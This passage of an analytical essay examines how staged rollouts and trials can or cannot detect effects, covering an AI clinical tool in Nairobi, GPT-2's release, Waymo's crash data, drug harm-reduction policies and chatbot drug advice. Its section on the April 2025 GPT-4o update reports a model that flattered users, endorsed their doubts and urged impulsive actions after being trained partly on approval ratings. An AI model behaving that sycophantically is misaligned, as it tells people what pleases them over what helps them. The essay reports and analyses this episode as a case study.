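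*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout with several of these features at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. In 2024, Penda introduced a version that clinicians had to call up themselves. An audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda then redesigned it to run automatically, and in 2025 gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic.

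The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain that difference.

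### How many people it takes

Small effects take large trials to detect. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, which express how much people differ from one another. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from ahead of 50% of the population to ahead of 52%. One person would hardly notice this, but it could matter a great deal across a billion users.

With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, a result counts as evidence of an effect if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and researchers want an 80% chance of such a result when the effect is real. For a trial to have this chance, called its power, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, solving 0.05 = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives about 6,300 people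 per group. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

The same reasoning explains the unclear result in Nairobi. To detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% with 80% power, Penda would have needed at least 24,000 patients per group, more than the whole study could enroll.

Even when a trial has enough people, the decision to expand depends on the rule used. The next table shows how often an app would advance to the next stage under three rules, after a trial with 6,300 people per group. Effects are in standard deviations.

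| Rule for expanding | True effect −0.05 | True effect 0 | True effect +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand unless the trial shows harm | 20% | 97.5% | Almost 100% |
| Expand if the trial rules out a harm of 0.05 or more | 2.5% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Expand only if the trial shows a benefit | Almost 0% | 2.5% | 80% |

The first and third rules put the burden of proof on opposite sides, and each leads to one kind of mistake a fifth of the time. The second rule stops nearly all the harmful apps and almost none of the helpful ones, but it lets through most apps that have no effect. A smaller trial would make the second rule much harder to pass, because the range of plausible effects would be wider.

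Finding out who benefits takes still more people. To detect a gap of 0.05 between the effects on two halves of the population, a trial needs about 25,000 people per group. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* also warns that searching for such differences easily produces false positives. If researchers examine ten separate subgroups and none has an effect, they still have a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive.

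A staged rollout can also miss rare harms. If 10,000 people use a capability and none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, so the trial rules out only higher rates at the usual 95% confidence. Among a billion users, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 cases. To rule out more than 1,000 cases at the same confidence, three million people would have to use the capability without any of them coming to serious harm.

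This assumes that somebody would notice every case and recognise its cause. If the harm also happens to non-users, as depression does, the company has to compare the rates in the two groups, which takes even more people.

### How a large trial can still mislead

People who sign up early may be richer, more skilled with computers or lonelier than those who come later. Choosing at random among volunteers does not solve this, because both groups then consist of early volunteers. Manski objects to the tradition of judging a study first by whether its findings hold for its own participants and only second by whether they hold for anyone else. He argues that both are equally important for someone deciding on a policy.

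If 10% of the population volunteers for a perfect trial, and it shows that an app raises the share of volunteers who are free of loneliness by 10 percentage points, the effect on the whole population could still be anywhere from −89 to +91 points. This is because the volunteers contribute 1 point and, without further assumptions, the other 90% could contribute anything from −90 to +90.

The trial may also measure the wrong outcome. A surrogate outcome is an early result used in place of the later one that matters, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. A surrogate can give the wrong sign if the capability also affects the later outcome by another route. For example, an app might improve its users' mood in the first week, which reduces their loneliness by 3 points over the following year, but also replace evenings with friends, which increases it by 5 points. A company that measures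 only mood will conclude that the app helps, and a larger trial will make it more confident of this. To find the mistake, the company has to track loneliness in some of the first users for the full year.

Small trials can also miss spillovers, as Manski notes. Suppose an AI tool that polishes job applications is worth 2 to each user but makes everyone's applications less impressive to employers. This second effect harms each applicant by 3 if everyone uses the tool, and by proportionally less if fewer people do.

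| Share using the tool | Effect on a user | Effect on a non-user | Difference | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.7 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −1 | No non-users | None to measure | −1 |

A company that compares users with non-users will find a benefit of 2 at every stage until the last, although the average effect is negative throughout. It could instead give the tool to everyone in randomly chosen towns and compare them with towns where nobody has it. This would reveal the −1 if people applied only for local jobs, but many effects of AI spread online from one town to another. The estimate would also be less precise, because there are far fewer towns than people.

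### Giving people a capability and offering it

Trials often assign people to use something, whereas companies usually just offer it, which makes it hard to use a trial to predict the result of an offer. Manski calls this the mixing problem and says that few researchers recognise it. In the Perry Preschool Project, the graduation rate was 67% with the programme and 49% without it. Given those results, the rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 100% if the programme had only been offered.

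To see why, we can divide the children into groups by whether they would finish school with the programme and whether they would finish without it. Many mixtures of these groups fit the experiment's results, including the two in this table.

| | If the programme harms as many children as possible | If it harms no one |
|---|---|---|
| Finish either way | 16% | 49% |
| Finish only with the programme | 51% | 18% |
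| Finish only without it | 33% | 0% |
| Never finish | 0% | 33% |
| Would finish if all enrolled | 67% | 67% |
| Would finish if none enrolled | 49% | 49% |
| Would finish under an offer | 16% to 100% | 49% to 67% |

In the middle column, all the children finish if every family makes the right choice, but only 16% do if every family whose choice matters gets it wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many children the programme harms or how well parents choose.

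The rate must lie between 49% and 67% if the programme never harms a child, or if parents in effect enrol their children at random. Neither assumption is safe to make about a companion app, because it may harm some people and those people may be the most attracted to it.

Randomising the offer itself avoids the mixing problem but takes a larger trial, because the company has to compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't. If 30% accept and the app improves their outcome by 0.05 standard deviations, the average effect of the offer is 0.015, which takes about 70,000 people per group to detect. The result also depends on how the company makes the offer. Korom and colleagues found that Penda's tool had a larger effect after managers actively encouraged clinicians to use it, so a different price or advertising campaign could change an app's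 effect.

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company wanted time to study the smaller versions before releasing larger ones, and to give others time to prepare. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download every version, so each stage brought a stronger model rather than a larger group of users.

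Researchers at Cornell University produced the most useful evidence by asking people how credible they found text from three of the versions. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase from the August version to the full model as a reason to release the full model. Comparing the scores was a reasonable way to judge one part of the full model's marginal effect over what people could already download. Other partners showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on detection alone.

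OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The company had watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues admit that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The number of users was unknown, so nobody could calculate an upper limit on the rate of misuse. The lack of observed misuse is also limited evidence about stronger models, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable.

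In August, OpenAI said that malicious use or a partner's findings could change its plan, but it did not specify how much evidence that would take. Stopping would have withheld only the next version, since nobody could recall the versions already released.

Meanwhile, the status quo was changing. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes several full or partial replications that year. By November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI finished its staged release partly to give developers a test case. The nine-month rollout produced useful knowledge about how convincing the text was and how hard it was to detect, but no estimate of whether the release did more good than harm. Such an estimate would have been nearly impossible without a comparison group.

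### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a comparison group when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version did well in automated tests and that users in a small A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and completed the rollout on 25 April.

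Two days later, it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns. The update had added the thumbs ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then tested whether users approved of it. None of these measures could reliably distinguish a helpful answer from a flattering one, so adding more users to the same test would not have helped. OpenAI's launch process also had no test for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company admitted that it had paid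 too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small stage might well have exposed the fault if OpenAI had chosen better outcomes to measure. The expert testers had noticed something before the launch, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in advance, as it later decided to do. Full release exposed the fault within a weekend, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week by OpenAI's count, but the episode may not support Gans's argument that some harms appear only in wide use.

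OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Their feedback may catch faults that ratings miss, but the volunteers may not be the people most easily harmed by flattery.

### Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has much better evidence about its effect, at least on ordinary streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance.

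The comparison isn't randomised. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but does not have the data to adjust for time of day. It also raises the human crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure.

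Driverless taxis could also add traffic. If their injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, they would increase the number of injury crashes only if more than 82% of their miles were ones nobody would otherwise have driven. Waymo therefore very likely reduces injury crashes on the streets it has served. This effect may become harder to track, though. *Rise of the machines*, the abstract of the institute's study, warns that its method of classifying written crash reports is unsustainable as fleets grow.

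Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically. Its crash comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively few miles.

Waymo expanded onto freeways in stages. It announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own employees (Waymo, 2024). According to *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (Axios, 2025), it tested with employees and their guests for more than a year before admitting some paying riders in three areas in November 2025. It paused the freeway service in May 2026, after several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. According to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), Waymo updated its software to handle such closures better before resuming in the summer.

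On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure, near San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

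The staged expansion limited how many people were exposed to the fault, and both the company and the regulator could stop the service quickly. But the return to freeways relied on a repair that did not prevent the problem from happening again. The millions of safe miles on city streets were poor evidence of how safe the service would be on a freeway with a lane closed.

The incidents do not show whether driverless cars make freeways more or less safe overall. Entering a construction zone is a proxy for injuring someone there, and human drivers also make dangerous mistakes on freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will remain until Waymo proves its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can work on that with simulations and closed tracks,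 but during the ban it cannot collect the driverless freeway miles needed to compare its cars with human drivers.

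## How drug policy dealt with measures that might reduce or increase harm

Drug policy officials have long faced decisions like California's about driverless cars, usually with weaker evidence. Many of their disputes concern harm reduction, or policy that makes a risky activity less harmful without requiring people to stop it. For example, syringe exchanges give clean needles to people who inject drugs, and supervised consumption sites let people use drugs they bring while trained staff watch for overdoses. Some governments have also decriminalised possession of small amounts, partly to make users less afraid to seek help.

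"Harm reduction" describes an aim. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a National Academies chapter on tobacco policy, warns that theory alone usually can't show whether a particular measure will achieve that aim.

### Harm per use and the amount of use

In 2001 the policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter proposed a formula for the total:

Total harm = harm per use × uses per user × number of users

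Harm here includes the effects on users' families and neighbours, and the cost of enforcing the law. Suppose a measure makes each use 30% less harmful. If people use drugs as much as before, total harm also falls by 30%. But if total use rises by 43%, the benefit disappears, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. That would happen if the number of users rose by 20% and each used drugs 20% more often. A measure that halved the harm per use would reduce total harm unless use at least doubled, whereas an 11% rise in use would cancel a 10% reduction in harm per use.

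Drug use might rise through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. More people may start using a drug that seems less dangerous, fewer may quit, some who had quit may start again, and current users may use it more often.

The best evidence on risk compensation comes from outside drug policy. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. According to the National Academies, later research refuted this finding. People do drive faster in safer cars, but fewer die overall. One study found that air bags reduced deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, although deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Researchers found no change in driving when the safety measure was largely invisible to the driver.

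In the 1990s, some American schools gave out condoms, and critics feared that this would lead more students to have sex. Four studies found little evidence that it did. In Seattle, students took large numbers of condoms, but condom use didn't rise, perhaps because students would otherwise have got them elsewhere.

These results make it unlikely that risk compensation always cancels the benefit of a safety measure, but they don't show how much compensation a new measure will cause. The National Academies therefore recommend treating mistakenly accepting a supposedly safer product as a worse error than mistakenly rejecting a good one. This puts the burden of proof on the product's supporters.

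### The arguments for and against harm reduction

Supporters of harm reduction point out that many people keep using drugs even when it is illegal. In *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, MacCoun (1996) argues that policies meant to reduce the number of users have left most of the harm from drug use in place, and that harsh enforcement also causes much harm. Supporters add that people have to survive to recover. Staff at Canada's supervised consumption sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, and the sites reported no deaths on their premises.

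Opponents of harm reduction think that fear of punishment and of the drug itself keeps some people from starting and pushes others into treatment. They say that helping people use drugs more safely sends the wrong message. This can be a prediction that more people will use drugs, which researchers can test. It can also be a moral objection to the state helping people do something wrong or self-destructive, which data on overdoses could not refute. MacCoun thinks supporters have to answer the worry about the message to win, and he concedes that some harm reduction measures might increase total harm.

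Many opponents also want the money to go to treatment. Nathaniel Day of the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence (CoRE), an Alberta government agency, told Global News that the people harm reduction services try to reach "can be helped" towards recovery.

Even naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, has caused a dispute of this kind. In 2018 the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee concluded that wider access to it had not reduced deaths and had contributed to more opioid use. Human Rights Watch (2018) replied that naloxone is meant to save lives, not to reduce drug use. That is a fair answer to the finding about opioid use, but it doesn't answer the finding that wider access had not reduced deaths.

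Other evidence suggests that distributing naloxone reduces deaths. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, a 2025 review, describes a study of Massachusetts towns that trained residents to use naloxone. Opioid death rates were 27% lower in towns that trained a few people, and 46% lower in towns that trained many, than in towns with no programme. The towns were not chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

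### Syringe exchanges

Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 American counties where an exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. She found that exchanges reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2%, or about one case per county per year, but increased opioid deaths by 21.6%, or two to three per county per year. Allowing for the margin of error, the increase in deaths could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%. If both estimates are right, the exchanges did more harm than good on these two measures, since few people would accept two extra deaths to prevent one HIV infection.

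Packham suggests that free supplies make injecting cheaper and that exchanges help users meet one another and find stronger drugs. At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment. In all 105 versions of her analysis, the estimated effect was an increase in deaths, and in 76 it was statistically significant. Deaths from alcohol and traffic accidents did not rise, which suggests that the counties were not becoming more dangerous in general.

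In a review for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Stacey McKenna objects that the study leaves out exchanges that opened and then closed. If those exchanges closed because they were no longer needed, the remaining ones would be in the places with the worst problems. This probably explains little of the study's result, since Packham knew of only two closures.

McKenna's objection about fentanyl is stronger. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, and it reached different towns at different times. If local health workers opened an exchange because they saw fentanyl coming, deaths would rise after the opening even if the exchange saved lives. Packham allowed for changes that affected a whole state in a given year, but not for a surge that began in one county. She found no sign that deaths were rising faster in these counties before the exchanges opened. That is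 some evidence against McKenna's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because fentanyl can arrive suddenly.

The increase in deaths came mainly from exchanges that opened in 2013 or later, after fentanyl had begun to spread. Packham takes this as evidence that exchanges became more dangerous as fentanyl spread, but her critics can argue that fentanyl itself caused the deaths. Her data also didn't show which exchanges handed out naloxone. More than half of American exchanges did, so her result may not apply to an exchange designed to prevent overdoses.

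The US government has since acted without an agreed answer. A July 2025 executive order halted federal funding for harm reduction services, according to Psychiatric News. In June 2026, researchers at CU Anschutz in Colorado published a simulation in which cuts to syringe programmes increased overdose deaths by up to 6.9%. Packham's estimates instead suggest that closing exchanges would reduce overdose deaths. The simulation can't settle this disagreement because its results follow from assumptions about what the exchanges do.

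### Decriminalisation in Oregon

On 1 February 2021, the ballot initiative Measure 110 made Oregon the first American state to decriminalise possession of small amounts of all drugs. The penalty became a $100 fine, which people could avoid by completing a health assessment. Overdose deaths then rose sharply, and researchers have disagreed about whether the law was responsible.

*Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2022) compared Oregon with a "synthetic Oregon", a weighted average of other states chosen to match Oregon's overdose deaths before it decriminalised drugs. From February to December 2021, Oregon had 977 overdose deaths, while the synthetic version had 796. Spencer attributed the difference of 181 (182 in the published version) to decriminalisation. When he repeated the calculation for other states, as if they had decriminalised drugs too, none diverged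 from its synthetic version as unusually as Oregon did.

*One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose* (Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, 2023) used the same method with somewhat different data and found no evidence of an association. Of the 49 comparison areas, 12 diverged at least as unusually as Oregon, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The best estimate was still an extra 0.268 deaths per 100,000 people per month, or about 11 deaths a month in a state of 4.2 million, compared with 16 in Spencer's study. The two studies therefore differ mainly on whether chance could explain the gap, and less on its size.

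Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, measured its spread by the percentage of drug samples submitted by police that contained it. In Oregon this percentage jumped in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. They also found a large rise in deaths before adjusting for fentanyl, but after the adjustment the estimate became slightly negative, with a margin of error from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years. If the adjustment is sound, Spencer's estimate of 182 extra deaths in 11 months is too high, but the law could still have either prevented deaths or caused them.

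*Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026) re-examined the question with data to the end of 2023. It estimates that decriminalisation led to about 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington, which had loosened its law after a court ruling in February 2021. The table converts the Oregon estimates into deaths per month.

| Study | Period | Adjusted for fentanyl | Estimated extra deaths per month in Oregon |
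|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | February to December 2021 | No | 16 |
| Joshi and colleagues | February 2021 to March 2022 | No | 11 |
| Zoorob and colleagues | 2021 and 2022 | No | 13 |
| Zoorob and colleagues | 2021 and 2022 | Yes | −4 |
| Hall and colleagues | 2021 to 2023 | No | 33 |

The dispute therefore depends mostly on how the analysis adjusts for fentanyl. Hall and colleagues argue that the measure of fentanyl may partly reflect the law itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that police send a laboratory 100 drug samples and 20 contain fentanyl. After decriminalisation, they make fewer arrests and send the same 20 but only 40 of the others. The share containing fentanyl rises from 20% to 33%, although the amount of fentanyl hasn't changed. Adjusting for this share would attribute to fentanyl deaths that the law may have caused. Adjusting for other measures of fentanyl still left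 an estimated increase in deaths from decriminalisation.

The City Journal essay *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* says that Hall and colleagues found no comparable rise in California, Nevada or Idaho. It also suggests that decriminalisation may have helped fentanyl spread. If so, even a perfect adjustment for fentanyl would hide part of the law's effect.

The law's defenders have other evidence. ACSH's *On Oregon's “Failed Experiment”* describes a 2026 study that found Oregon's overdose trend turned upward in December 2019, 14 months before the law took effect. The law can't have started that rise, although it could have made it steeper. The Drug Policy Alliance's *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon* points out that deaths began to fall in March 2024, while the law was still in force.

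But deaths were falling nationally too. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, report that fentanyl deaths roughly halved between June 2023 and August 2025. They found that neither access to naloxone nor the ease of prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, had changed enough to explain this. Because deaths can halve for reasons that have little to do with such policies, the effect of one state's law is hard to see in its total deaths.

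The 2026 estimates make it harder to maintain that Measure 110 had no effect on deaths, but they don't settle the question. They also concern decriminalisation without much new treatment. Oregon had planned to spend about $300 million on treatment and recovery services every two years, but had paid out only $40 million by June 2022. Spencer cites a study that found drug deaths fell after Portugal decriminalised possession in 2001. Portugal also expanded treatment and prevention, so the effects of decriminalisation may depend on the treatment and prevention that come with it.

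### Supervised consumption sites

Researchers agree that supervised consumption sites prevent deaths on their premises, but they are less sure about the effect on deaths across a whole city or province. In a review for the Public Health Agency of Canada, *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) found six studies, all Canadian.

The two studies with comparison groups, in British Columbia and Ontario, found no significant association between the sites and province-wide deaths. Some local results were more favourable. After sites opened in Edmonton, opioid deaths fell by about six per month, but that study had no comparison group. In Toronto, overdose death rates fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site and by 24% further away, though the second fall could be due to chance. The reviewers judged the Toronto study to have a high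 risk of bias because it did not control for other differences between the neighbourhoods.

Even if the sites work, they should have only a small effect on the whole province. In Ontario, they cover less than 1% of the occasions when people risk an overdose. If each occasion is equally dangerous, preventing every death on the occasions they cover would reduce the province's overdose deaths by less than 1%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Most people who die of an overdose are at home, often alone. A province-wide study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence about whether more sites would save lives, but it also doesn't support claims that the existing ones have greatly reduced the death toll.

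In March 2026 a study of the closure of an overdose prevention site in Red Deer, Alberta, attracted more attention. The province had announced the closure in September 2024 and shut the site in March 2025. Researchers at CoRE followed 381 people who had used the site and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. They found no significant change in emergency department visits, ambulance calls for suspected opioid overdoses, or deaths. More of the Red Deer clients received medication for opioid addiction after the announcement, but their hospital admissions rose slightly after the closure.

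CoRE announced that the closure had "led to no increase in overdose deaths". The study had not reported overdose deaths separately, and it counted only 11 deaths from any cause in the 26 weeks before and after the closure. Even if all 11 were in Red Deer, at least 10 would have had to come after the closure to show a statistically significant increase. If closing the site had doubled the death rate, the chance of such a result would still have been only about 8%. For ambulance calls, the study could reliably detect only a rise of 96% or more. CATIE, a Canadian organisation that provides information on HIV and hepatitis C, points out that the researchers themselves warned about this lack of statistical power.

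*Critical Appraisal of “Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure”* (2026), by the Ontario drug policy research group ODPRN, found further problems with the study. A mobile addiction clinic opened beside the Red Deer site in December 2024, which could explain why more clients received medication. The day after the closure, a team began patrolling the area to treat overdoses, possibly without calling an ambulance. The critics also complained that the study's lead author had not disclosed payment for expert testimony supporting Ontario's closures.

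Figures for the whole city look much worse. The Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026) reports that ambulance crews responded to 263 opioid events in the nine months after the closure, up from 124 in the same period a year earlier. But carfentanil, an even stronger opioid, was also spreading. It was present in 4% of Red Deer's drug deaths in 2024 and 36% in 2025, while in Lethbridge the figure rose only from 0% to 6%. So neither side can tell from these numbers what effect the closure had.

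City Journal argues that if such sites save lives, closing the site while carfentanil was spreading should have been especially deadly, so the lack of a visible increase in deaths is evidence against them. That would be a good argument if the study had been large enough to detect such an increase. Studying the question again may be difficult, because Alberta was also closing the Lethbridge site by February 2026, according to The Tyee's *Two More Alberta Safe Consumption Sites Close* (2026).

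### How governments decided in the meantime

Governments acted while these disputes continued, and several gave temporary permission, which left them able to reverse the decision. From January 2023, Canada's health department exempted adults in British Columbia from criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of certain drugs. The exemption lasted three years, and the province would have had to ask for an extension. In Oregon, by contrast, the new law would have stayed in force until legislators changed it.

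A time limit forces a government to review a policy but does not provide a comparison group. British Columbia's pilot covered the whole province at once, so no part of it was left for comparison. Overdose deaths reached a record in 2023, the pilot's first year. When the health minister, Josie Osborne, announced the end of the pilot in January 2026, she could only say that it was hard to attribute those deaths to any single factor, Radio NL reported.

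A 2025 study compared British Columbia with other provinces to assess both the decriminalisation pilot and an earlier policy of prescribing safer opioids to people at risk. According to the summary quoted in PAN's *Debunking bad science and statistics with Doctors for Safer Drug Policy* (2025), overdose hospitalisations rose after the prescribing policy began, but deaths did not change, and hospitalisations rose further after decriminalisation. Hospitalisations are an uncertain measure of harm, because they can rise if more people overdose or if more people call for help, and encouraging people to seek help was one of the pilot's aims.

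British Columbia let the exemption lapse on 31 January 2026. Osborne said the pilot had not delivered the results the province hoped for. Lazenby (2026), in *Decriminalization won’t be renewed*, reported that she cited increased public drug use and street disorder. The province had already responded to these problems in May 2024 by having the exemption withdrawn for most public places. The 2026 decision therefore ended what remained of the policy, and advocates could reasonably say that decriminalizing private possession was never tested separately.

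Oregon reversed its policy before most of the research was published. OPB (2023), the state's public broadcaster, reported that 63% of voters in an April 2023 poll wanted criminal penalties back. That September, Joshi and colleagues published their finding of no association, while opponents of the law cited Spencer's study. A spokeswoman for the campaign to restore penalties told Jefferson Public Radio (2023) that the campaign's argument held "regardless of either study", because overdoses were soaring and people needed to get into treatment.

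Legislators voted to restore penalties in March 2024, and the change took effect on 1 September. Zoorob and colleagues published their study four days later. Portland State University researchers attributed most of the rise in deaths to the pandemic and fentanyl in a three-year evaluation that ended in August 2025 (OPB, 2025). Hall and colleagues' contrary estimate came a year later.

The new Oregon law lets counties offer some people "deflection", which means a treatment programme instead of prosecution. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that in roughly the first year, 1,727 people qualified and 1,308 entered a programme, but about 48% did not complete it. The programmes are in a pilot stage until 2027, and the Oregon Criminal Justice Commission planned to publish an evaluation in November 2026. The evaluation will have to account for programmes that use different entry rules and definitions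 of success.

In 2024, Ontario's provincial government banned supervised drug consumption sites within 200 metres of a school or daycare, which affected ten sites, and prohibited new ones. It offered money for treatment hubs that could not supervise drug use. A court temporarily halted the closures in 2025, but nine sites had already converted to hubs. Filter's *Despite Court Win, Few Consumption Sites Saved From Ontario Shutdown* reported that the order had saved only two sites.

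On 16 March 2026 Ontario announced it would end funding for seven more sites. The announcement, reproduced in Bob Bailey MPP's *Province ending funding for all drug injection sites* (2026), describes this as a response to "local concerns over public safety". The Red Deer study had appeared six days earlier. CATIE notes that people have cited the study in decisions about closures, but it cannot have prompted a policy that began in 2024.

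In all three places, public disorder and voters' impatience seem to have mattered more than estimates of the effect on deaths. Rising deaths did matter politically in Oregon, but mainly because they were a visible failure, regardless of their cause. The reversals could still be rational, because disorder harms people who don't use drugs, and MacCoun and Reuter's formula includes such harm. Residents can also see drug use in the street, but a policy's effect on overdose deaths can only be estimated.

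Officials rarely compared disorder under a drug policy with what would have happened without it. Jefferson Public Radio described a New York University study which found that decriminalisation in Oregon led to fewer arrests for possession but no increase in arrests for violent crime. Arrests are an imperfect measure of disorder because they also depend on police decisions, and they would not reflect much of what bothered people about public drug use.

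In principle, a province could have run a better test by introducing the policy in randomly chosen towns, counting deaths and public complaints in towns with and without it, and saying beforehand what results would lead it to continue. People might have travelled to the towns with looser rules, but Spencer found little sign that users had moved to Oregon to take drugs. His estimates of extra deaths were similar for Oregon residents (181) and for everyone who died there (196). Overdose deaths are also common enough for a trial across many towns to detect a large effect, whereas the Red Deer study had only 11 deaths.

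### Chatbots that give advice on safer drug use

AI companies face a similar decision when someone asks a chatbot how much of a drug to take or whether two drugs are dangerous together. The chatbot can refuse, or it can give the kind of advice harm reduction workers give, such as not to take opioids with alcohol or when no one else is around.

The case for letting chatbots answer questions about drug use is that many people who ask have already decided to take the drug. Refusing to answer withholds a warning and may send them to a worse source. The case against is that a friendly answer, available at any hour, makes drug use seem normal, especially to teenagers. A chatbot may also get a dose wrong, or gradually give in to a user who keeps asking. In January 2026, SFGate reported that a 19-year-old Californian had died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs over many months. Such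 a death is a strong reason to look for faults in the product, but it can't show whether drug advice from chatbots causes more deaths than it prevents, because overdoses avoided after a warning aren't reported in the news.

MacCoun and Reuter's formula implies that advice which makes each use 30% less harmful reduces total harm unless the people who receive it use drugs at least 43% more. The effect may differ between kinds of advice. Explaining how to recognise an overdose is useful only once something has gone wrong, and research on cars suggests that such measures change behaviour least, although Doleac and Mukherjee's claim about naloxone is a reason for caution. Helping someone plan a stronger or longer high is much more likely to increase use. A company could therefore allow the first kind of advice and refuse the second, even if it doesn't know the effect of drug advice as a whole.

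Health agencies and charities already publish warnings about dangerous drug combinations, so a chatbot that repeats them probably has little effect on someone who would have looked them up. It could have a larger effect, good or bad, when it applies general advice to a person's own weight, medicines and plans.

A company could randomly vary how its chatbot answers borderline questions, though it would be hard to justify withholding a warning that might save a life. If one in 1,000 people who ask about drugs dies of an overdose within a year, the trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths. The company would also have to find out who had died, which it couldn't learn from chat logs. It could measure sooner whether people understood a warning or said they would follow it, but neither would show whether they went on to use drugs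 more often.

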